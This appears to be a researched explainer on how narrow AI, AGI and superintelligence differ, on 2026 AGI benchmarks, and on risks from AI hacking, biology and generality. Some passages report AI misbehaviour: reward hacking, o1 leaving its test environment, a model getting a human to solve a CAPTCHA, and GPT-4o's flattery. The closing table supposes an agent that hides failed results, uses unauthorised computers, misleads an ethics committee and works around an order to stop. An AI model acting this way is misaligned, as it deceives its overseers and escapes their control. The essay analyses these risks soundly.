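# Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence: which poses the near-term risk, and where sceptics go wrong

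## What separates narrow AI from general AI and superintelligence?

Researchers usually classify artificial intelligence (AI) by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with people. Narrow AI is built for one task or a few similar ones. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, whether or not it does them as well as a person. Examples include ChatGPT and other large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. No superintelligence exists, but whether any AGI exists became disputed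 in 2026, partly because of what the newest systems can do and partly because people define the term differently.

Today's best-known AI systems don't fit any of the three classes that many writers use: narrow, general and superintelligent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single narrow function at human level or better. It reports that most experts still put ChatGPT in this class, with Siri and Alexa, though some disagree. But ChatGPT can draft letters, debug code and explain tax rules, so it does not perform a single narrow function. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, avoid this problem by treating general-purpose AI as a separate class. It covers models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, regardless of how they compare with people.

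The word AGI has a longer and messier history. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. OpenAI's charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions of AGI and closely related concepts, and found that they cover different machines. Under one definition, the chatbots of 2023 are AGI because of their breadth alone. Another includes a test that only a robot could pass, since it requires competent cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

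### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Generality, the breadth of tasks a system can do, is different from skill, and a system can easily have one without the other. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but can do nothing else, so superhuman performance alone does not amount to superintelligence. The chatbots of 2023, by contrast, would attempt almost any task in text but were mediocre at most of them.

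Breadth and performance are still connected, because nobody can count the tasks a system "can do" without first deciding how well it has to do them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so the same model can be very general at the level of an unskilled person and much narrower at the level of an expert. Breadth also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out five levels, the highest being a system that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks in every domain. They were responding to Morris and colleagues, whom they criticised, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for offering only two categories, narrow and general.

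Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction, is another separate property. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, describes AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, where "intelligence" means competence at a task. Whether intelligence is a single quantity is disputed, but this definition doesn't require it to be. Fairly ordinary machines can have some of these properties without the others.

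An AI system is hardest to control when it combines autonomy, competence and generality. AlphaFold is highly competent in its domain but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous enough to work all afternoon without anyone steering it, but it can do little besides cut grass, and its owner can pick it up and switch it off when it misbehaves. A future self-driving car that drives better than any human would be both highly autonomous and highly competent. The risk of people becoming unable to correct or stop it would still be negligible, because it could only drive, and could not write software, rent computers or persuade officials.

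This claim is only about control. A fleet of such cars with a shared fault could kill a lot of people while remaining entirely under its owners' control. The claim also holds only as long as the car stays narrow, so it would no longer apply if a manufacturer connected the driving system to a general-purpose model with internet access.

The people who deploy a system largely determine its autonomy, unlike its breadth or skill. A language model that answers one question at a time has little autonomy. The same model gains far more, without retraining, when they give it a web browser, a file system and an instruction to finish a week's project. Developers call such a system an agent.

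### Attempts to measure AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to replace a single threshold for general AI with a series of levels, much as engineers grade driving automation. Their grid classifies systems by breadth and performance. Above the lowest level, it compares systems with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is judged against that of fluent writers. The grid's entries date from September 2023.

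| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
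| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the "Competent" level but was at the "Emerging" level in most other areas, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so its overall rating was "Emerging AGI". The grid leaves out physical work, and a machine's place on it does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or thinks as people do. Morris and colleagues also hold that a system only has to demonstrate a capability, even if nobody has put the system to use. The grid's great weakness, which they admit, is that it lacks the standard set of tasks needed to place a system unambiguously.

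*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases versatility on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test results. The paper takes ten abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, nine points out of ten for general knowledge, and zero for storing long-term memories.

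That zero has drawn much of the criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging the ten scores because it treats abilities as though one could make up for another. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero averages 90%, but the geometric mean of its scores (the tenth root of their product) is zero.

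This weakens the definition less than it seems to, because only 100% counts as AGI, and a system with a zero anywhere cannot reach 100%, whatever the weights. It does make the scores in between harder to interpret. GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it had covered 57% of the distance, because the missing abilities may be the hardest to build, or may turn out to be easy once someone finds the right method. Reynolds's question is harder to settle. People with severe amnesia can still reason and converse well, though few of them could hold down an ordinary job unaided.

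This measure also does not match the scheme of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues test what a system can do when given a task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their construct leaves out autonomous action, and that they do not say whether performance on request is enough. A system could therefore score 100% and still fall short of AGI as *Keep the Future Human* describes it.

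Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have proposed another method. They too list ten faculties, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. The tests should be private, so that a model cannot have been trained on the answers. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, and the system's score for each faculty would be the share of those people it outperforms. The scores would not be combined into a total, which a high score in one faculty could inflate. The method has not yet produced results. The profiles published in March 2026 are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues warn of large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

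### How the systems of 2026 fare

So we can learn little about the newest models from the more careful measures. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still lists GPT-5's 57% as its latest figure. The debate over whether AGI has arrived has instead relied on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Human testers showed that every game is solvable. The leading models at first scored close to zero, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on one run and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

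The same model produced both scores, but it ran in different harnesses, the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's harness let the model carry notes forward through a game. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long sessions. It is not obvious which score should count as the model's. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but concede that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

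The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score. The test's makers said they were not claiming AGI, and their caution seems right. As R&D World noted, the games are bounded and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Most jobs are neither bounded nor deterministic. But the jump from under 1% to 62.7% on the stricter set-up is a very large gain in handling unfamiliar problems, and anyone who had cited the earlier scores as proof of a lasting limit was wrong.

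Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than ARC Prize, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, links the post to the unveiling of GPT-6 Astra. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

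The consultancy Forrester had published a definition of AGI a year earlier. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* finds that GPT-6 Astra meets the first of four stages. The model writes its own tools and learns during a session, though it loses what it learned when the session ends. To meet the first stage, a system must work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carry out interrelated tasks over days, identify gaps in its own knowledge, and refine its actions using memory and self-critique. That standard falls far short of matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forrester and Marcus could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

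The dispute predates GPT-6 Astra. In February, a commentary in *Nature* declared that language models are AGI, because nobody requires humans to be perfect before calling them intelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes this and traces the claim to functionalism, a theory that ties having a mind to what a system does. The philosophical disagreement is real, but it has little bearing on which tasks the systems can complete.

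### Is AGI an empty concept?

People disagree so much about whether the same machines count as AGI that the term can seem meaningless. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. A critic could go further and argue that the concept is empty because no scientific line divides AGI from narrow AI.

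One reply is that a vague boundary can still mark a real difference. Day differs from night even though no particular minute separates them. The difference between narrow and general-purpose AI is easy to observe. A language model can summarise a court judgment when a user types a one-sentence request, whereas AlphaFold can't, and its developers would need a different system to do it.

The reply answers the claim that there is no difference, but not the whole objection. "AGI" has blurry edges, as "day" does, but it also has several meanings. Anyone who uses the word has to say which one they mean, and any law that attaches duties to it has to define it. The objection is also strong against announcements that AGI arrived on a given day. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which takes the dangers very seriously, expects no clear finish line. It recommends watching specific abilities instead,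 such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

### Uneven capability

There is no finish line because abilities do not arrive together. One system can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, which researchers often call jaggedness. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that wrote code and answered expert-level science questions, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. The contrast was sharper in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but still did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the failure to the harness, which had not let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

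Such a model is far too broad to be narrow AI. It also fails any definition of AGI that requires matching people at every ability, and it may fall far short of people on one ability while surpassing every living expert on another. A label based on its average ability is therefore a very poor predictor of how well it will do on the next task.

The gaps also change over time. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd used Pokémon as an example of an easy task lasting several days that frontier models could not finish. By July, OpenAI listed Pokémon FireRed among the games that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten. So although a list of failures is good evidence that a system is not yet AGI, it doesn't reliably predict what systems will be unable to do next year.

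The order in which an AI system gains abilities may matter more for risk than whether it is called narrow or general. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an AI system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI, because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

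People disagree about how soon AI will match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and how soon after that it might surpass them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of this apparent disagreement comes from definitions, because forecasters are dating different events. People disagree separately about what harm such systems would do, or enable people to do, once they existed. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may regard it as one more useful product, while someone who thinks it is a century away may still consider it the most dangerous thing anyone could build. Both get called sceptics, so it helps to ask whether a given sceptic doubts the timing or the danger.

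## Could AI that is not general cause a catastrophe?

People who think AGI is a century away may still have good reason to fear AI, because a system needs only one dangerous skill to help someone do great harm. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, makes this case with the example of biological weapons. An expert who wanted to create a new one would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, not AGI. The article applies the same reasoning to large-scale cyberattacks and to dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It predicts that, because AI's abilities develop unevenly, the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. It acknowledges that loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system,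 does depend on AGI.

These examples differ widely in scale. A dirty bomb would contaminate part of a city. The article also mentions translators who have lost work to AI, and the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have contributed to several suicides. These harms are serious but far from a global catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but humanity can recover, and existential when humanity can never recover. Whether a dangerous skill leads to harm on that scale depends on who has to act and what obstacles they face.

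The Transformer article uses "narrow AI capabilities" for those of both specialised tools and general-purpose models that happen to be very good at something dangerous. This obscures a difference between the two that mattered a good deal in 2026.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialised models trained on the sequences or structures of proteins, genes or whole genomes. They predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones, and scientists use them to develop drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used one called Evo to design viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory.

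Software that can search for safer molecules can often search for more harmful ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites an experiment in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether drug-discovery methods could design toxic chemicals resembling the nerve agent VX. She takes it as a sign that such tools substantially lower the technical barriers to making weapons. The experiment supports a more limited conclusion, because the company generated designs on a computer but did not make the chemicals.

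Before a design can cause a catastrophe, someone with the right training, equipment and materials has to make it in a laboratory, test whether it behaves as the software predicted, and produce more of it. Software speeds up the design work far more than it speeds up this laboratory work. Someone also has to be willing to release the result, and few people have both the skill and the wish to kill indiscriminately.

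Once a contagious pathogen is released, though, it copies itself, so vaccines, immunity and quarantine would limit the damage, not the attackers' resources. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 50 and 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie. Biology is therefore the most convincing example of a specialised tool contributing to a global catastrophe, even though several difficult steps still depend on people.

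A specialised design tool might help an expert create a pathogen worse than any known one, whereas a general-purpose chatbot might help many more people try to make a known one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give this help, and a novice with good instructions would still lack an expert's practical experience. But the companies were worried about chatbots built for general use, not specialised biology software.

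### Hacking skill in general-purpose models

The evidence is much stronger for cyberattack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it declined to release to the public because of its ability to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own tests, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

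Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for hacking, and that these abilities emerged from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". However, the company had worked hard on programming, which is closely related to hacking. The same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws, and it would be very hard to keep one ability without the other.

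The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, built around computers that run industrial equipment, in three of ten.

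These were easier targets than a well-run bank. The AI Security Institute gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The April results therefore show that Mythos could take over small, poorly defended networks, but not how it would fare against strong defences.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and warns that similar abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people who will not use them safely. Anthropic reported that by late May it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The bottleneck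 had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

Sources disagree about how much this has achieved. VulnCheck, which sells security services, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. It knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that the ledger covers only flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects, so it omits repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products.

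VulnCheck's count is a good reason not to assume that every finding prevented a disaster. The findings are still a cause for concern, because someone else with a similar model could find and exploit any real flaw that nobody has fixed.

### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both flaws had existed for decades and that some sites, including certain Wikipedia services, went offline until their owners could install the fixes. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had done badly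 at the simple games of ARC-AGI-3.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's security team, which traced one attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. That attempt does not refute OpenAI, because details may already have leaked, but it shows that defenders had lost some of their head start.

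SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the feared wave of break-ins had not yet come. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the profession had overreacted. The absence of mass attacks can't answer that question by itself, because website owners had rushed to install the fixes, which may have prevented the attacks.

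In all of these cases people chose the target and started the model. Malicious programs can spread between computers without further human effort, and a long failure of power and water supplies would kill many people. But victims can disconnect machines, restore backups and install fixes, and different organisations run different software. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with earlier automated testing tools, though they warn of a tumultuous period before then. A cyberattack could conceivably affect a tenth of humanity, but it would have to disable essential services in many countries and keep them disabled while engineers worked to restore them.

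### Nuclear stability

Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe without adding destructive power, because nuclear weapons already exist. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. A specialised AI system that could find those submarines and launchers using satellite images and sonar recordings would weaken that protection. A government that felt exposed might build more weapons, keep them on higher alert or plan to fire early in a crisis. It might do the same if it only believed that its rival had such a system.

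AI could also mislead the people who decide whether to go to war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. He had reasons to doubt it and a few minutes to consider them. Operators of a faster system with a better record might have less time to question an alarm and be less inclined to do so. Cyberattacks add to the problem because a government that finds an intruder in its military networks can't easily tell spying from preparation for war.

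A leader or officer still has to order a nuclear launch, unless a government automates that decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of it, but this does little to stop a president from launching because of a machine's error. Oceans are also very hard to search, and a country whose submarines become easier to find can change how it hides them. It is hard to put a probability on this danger because the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives and on old near-misses. The possible scale of the harm is not in doubt, and it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

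### Persuasion, dependence and dictatorship

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has examined which dangers would remain if AI systems were narrow and did not act as agents with their own goals. He calls his analysis very speculative and finds several of the candidates weak. If societies relied on a single AI system to run the internet or the electricity grid, one fault could do enormous damage, but he expects normal precautions to deal with this because the danger is easy to foresee and people already distrust AI. Addictive AI products might become a large public health problem, but many people avoid heroin because they know what it does. He also doubts that economic inequality alone would do permanent harm under a reasonably democratic government, since poorer citizens could still vote to share the wealth.

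His confidence about critical services is open to challenge. One reader of his analysis raised the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down within minutes despite ordinary precautions. But prices recovered most of their losses the same day, so the episode is also evidence that such failures can be brief.

Ngo takes manipulation more seriously. A developer can collect a lot of data on what persuades people, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. He distinguishes intense manipulation of chosen individuals, such as politicians, from propaganda aimed at whole populations. Politicians would have good reason to act quickly against targeted manipulation because they would be its most likely victims. Propaganda would probably affect each person less, but it would be much harder to suppress and could help an authoritarian movement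 take power.

One of Ngo's gravest concerns is what such a movement might do next. Dictators depend on officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. The more of that work AI does, the smaller the ruling group can be, and Ngo's extreme case is a single ruler whom nobody can remove. This is a strong argument about AI, but it is doubtful that it applies to narrow AI. Face recognition helps a regime find dissidents, but people still have to arrest, guard and try them, and replacing all those people would take machines with a very wide range of skills. Ngo assumes AI advanced enough to give its owners a decisive strategic advantage.

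### Damage that accumulates

Most of these dangers involve a recognisable disaster. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also ruin civilisation gradually. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes human extinction or permanent decline in one abrupt event. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

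Her illustration is set in 2035. Convincing fake videos have made people unsure what to believe, and criminals break into household devices. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who become afraid to speak, while complex AI-designed investments make markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust their governments or the news. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each problem makes the others worse, so together they do far more damage than they would separately.

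Under this hypothesis, nobody has to want civilisation to end. Criminals, traders and security agencies pursue their own aims, and no single authority is responsible for the combined effect. Societies limit the damage by passing laws, replacing bad software and rebuilding trust, so the hypothesis requires harm to build up faster than people can undo it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports this. It showed that a shock can spread around the world in weeks, but supply chains and economies recovered, and international connections also helped to distribute vaccines. Her scenario also depends heavily on the attack on three continents' power grids, which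 would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

Some critics find the hypothesis too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the complexity makes it more realistic and that computer simulations could refine it. But being realistic does not make it a forecast, and it will be difficult to test until somebody can say what level of damage would be irreversible. It is more useful as a warning against judging each harm in isolation.

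Gradual harm and narrow AI do not necessarily go together. In Kasirzadeh's gradual scenario, the most advanced AI systems run much of the world, and she notes that an extremely capable narrow system could also cause a sudden catastrophe. Ngo's analysis of narrow AI once included a slow catastrophe described by the researcher Paul Christiano, but Ngo removed it when Christiano said he had not meant narrow systems.

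### Is narrow AI the nearer danger?

The claim that narrow AI is the nearer danger is right if it means that AI could cause serious harm before AGI exists. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol are enough to establish this for cyberattacks. Sceptics who dismiss the danger because language models will never match people at everything are mistaken, since a model needs only the skills for a cyberattack to cause serious harm.

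If the claim means that specialised products are more dangerous than general-purpose models, the events of 2026 count against it. Software companies had used specialised testing programs for years. According to Anthropic, such tools had run one faulty line of code in FFmpeg, a program that handles video, five million times without detecting the flaw, and Mythos found it by reading and reasoning about the code. The flaw was not especially dangerous, but the comparison suggests that broad ability helped make the model good at this work. Mythos was also Anthropic's strongest model for programming in general, whereas the Transformer article would have led one to expect it to be mediocre at everything else.

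In biology, specialised tools probably matter most for designing something new, and general-purpose models for helping people who lack training. A general-purpose agent that can operate specialised tools could also give less skilled people some of the benefit of software that only experts can now use well.

A developer therefore cannot avoid creating a dangerous skill just by not building a product for it. A company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at hacking, and may only find out when it tests the finished model. Anthropic controlled who could use Mythos, and by October it offered vetted security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models. Controls like these work only as long as every company with such models chooses to apply them.

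## What dangers does generality add?

A general system could add new dangerous skills to those that specialised tools and chatbots already have, and it could also reduce the need for human help. In nearly all the cases so far, people had to choose the target, run the software, do the laboratory work or carry out the orders. A system that can plan, write programs, manage money and negotiate could take over much of that work, so a harmful plan that once needed many people might need only a few. Generality therefore affects who could prevent a disaster, as well as how large it could be.

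### Plans that need fewer people

Ngo's observation that dictators depend on people who can refuse applies to most large crimes. Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each with a 10% chance of backing out or informing on the others. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along with it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Replacing one of them with a specialised system raises this only to about 14%, while replacing 18 with a general system raises it to 81%.

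These numbers are only an illustration, because real conspirators recruit people they trust. But the same check operates inside ordinary organisations. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that corporations can do far more than individuals, yet human abilities still limit them and human values guide them. A corporation staffed entirely by AI would lack those constraints. They are imperfect, since plenty of organisations have found willing staff for terrible projects.

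AI systems can refuse too, because developers train them to turn down harmful requests. A would-be dictator might find a well-trained model less obedient than a police force. However, copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so someone who finds a way around one copy's refusals can probably use it on all of them.

### Methods nobody expected

Engineers make a machine safe partly by listing what it could do wrong. This is hard with AI because systems often satisfy their instructions in ways their designers did not intend. Carlsmith describes a system trained to race a boat in a game, with rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

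Even very narrow programs can surprise people. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, describes a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers, which nobody had thought of as part of the problem. The surprise was harmless because the program could only rearrange a circuit.

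A general agent has many more routes to a goal because it can combine skills from different fields. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions two early cases. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests, and another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. Neither case did much harm, and o1 arguably helped the testers. But someone testing o1's programming skills might not have thought to check whether it could leave the test environment.

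Developers can't simply train this inventiveness away, because finding solutions that people would miss is much of what makes advanced AI useful. Breadth also makes ordinary precautions less reliable. Carlsmith compares an AI system to a contractor whose employer keeps him honest partly by denying him access to the company's bank account. The precaution fails if the contractor is a good hacker. A general system used for bookkeeping may also be good at hacking, even if its user never asked for that skill.

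### Copies that can form an organisation

Raising and educating a human expert takes decades, but a company can copy a trained model as easily as any other large file. Each running copy still needs chips and electricity, which limits how many can work at once.

Companies can copy narrow systems as easily as general ones, but a million copies of AlphaFold could still only predict protein shapes. Copies of a general system could divide a project among themselves, with some writing software, some checking it and others dealing with suppliers. Their owner could expand this workforce in an afternoon by making more copies.

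Anthropic hopes to sell something like this. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's October share-offering document describes a future in which its Claude models become millions of autonomous collaborators, working on assignments that last weeks. Anthropic also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace. Copies of one model also share the same blind spots, whereas human colleagues make different mistakes and often catch each other's. But a developer that finds a fault can correct every copy at once, provided it still controls them.

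### AI research

A model that is good at chemistry might help someone make a new poison. A model that is good at AI research could help produce a successor that is better at chemistry, hacking and persuasion, so safety tests on the current model are less useful for predicting what the company will have a year later. AI already does part of this work. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding tools, reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed inside the company in September 2026. That figure does not measure the code's quality or how quickly AI could speed up research as a whole, which involves much more than writing code.

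It is less clear that this danger requires a general system. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can automate AI research one task at a time, using one tool to search for better training methods, another to find better model designs, and so on. Each improvement would speed up the next, but no single system would need to be general or to modify itself. He may be right that this is possible, but at Anthropic a general-purpose model is doing much of this work.

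### Danger without an intelligence explosion

Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2015 that general AI would threaten humanity's existence even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. In such an explosion, machines would design better machines so quickly that they left humans far behind. Krakovna considered this relatively likely, but many sceptics think it sounds like science fiction. They conclude that there is little to fear because they believe the case for worrying about general AI depends on an explosion.

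Companies and governments would still have strong incentives to keep building more powerful systems, and there is no particular reason to think human intelligence is the limit. Developers would still struggle to specify what people want. For example, a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible does not want it to ignore pedestrians. A system might also understand human values perfectly without adopting them, just as people understand that they evolved to like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but still eat too much of it. Krakovna also expects advanced systems to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals, though it would take a separate argument to show whether and why a machine would act against people in this way.

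The last danger she describes is that a general system with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, after which it might be impossible to shut down. The hacking has looked much more plausible since Claude Mythos Preview took over simulated company networks. The copying is harder than it sounds, because the leading models need large numbers of specialised chips and could not run on an ordinary hijacked laptop as a computer virus does.

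Krakovna doubts that progress without an intelligence explosion would be slow enough for humans to stay in control. Governments and universities might fail to keep up even with a system that took months or years to surpass people, and rival countries are bad at coordinating. But years would still be far better than days, because people could use the time to find faults, pass laws and repair software. Her argument succeeds against anyone who dismisses all the risk because an explosion seems unlikely, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

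### One goal, two systems

Suppose a hospital research group wants a drug that shrinks pancreatic tumours. It first tries a specialised tool that scores each molecule on a list for how likely it is to work. It then gives the same goal to a general agent with an email account, a budget, internet access and permission to order laboratory work.

| Possible problem | Specialised tool | General agent |
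|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the wrong measure | Gives high scores to molecules that shrink tumours but destroy the liver | Runs the trial on patients who were likely to improve anyway |
| Unreliable evidence | Repeats errors in its training data | Also leaves failed experiments out of its report |
| Wasting or taking resources | Sends chemists after useless molecules | Overspends, or uses computers that nobody authorised it to use |
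| Misleading people | Displays more confidence than its data support | Plays down side effects when it writes to patients and the ethics committee |
| Helping a malicious user | Suggests toxic molecules | Suggests them, orders the ingredients and arranges delivery |
| Failing to stop | Finishes its calculation after someone has lost interest in it | Leaves other programs running, or works around an instruction to stop |

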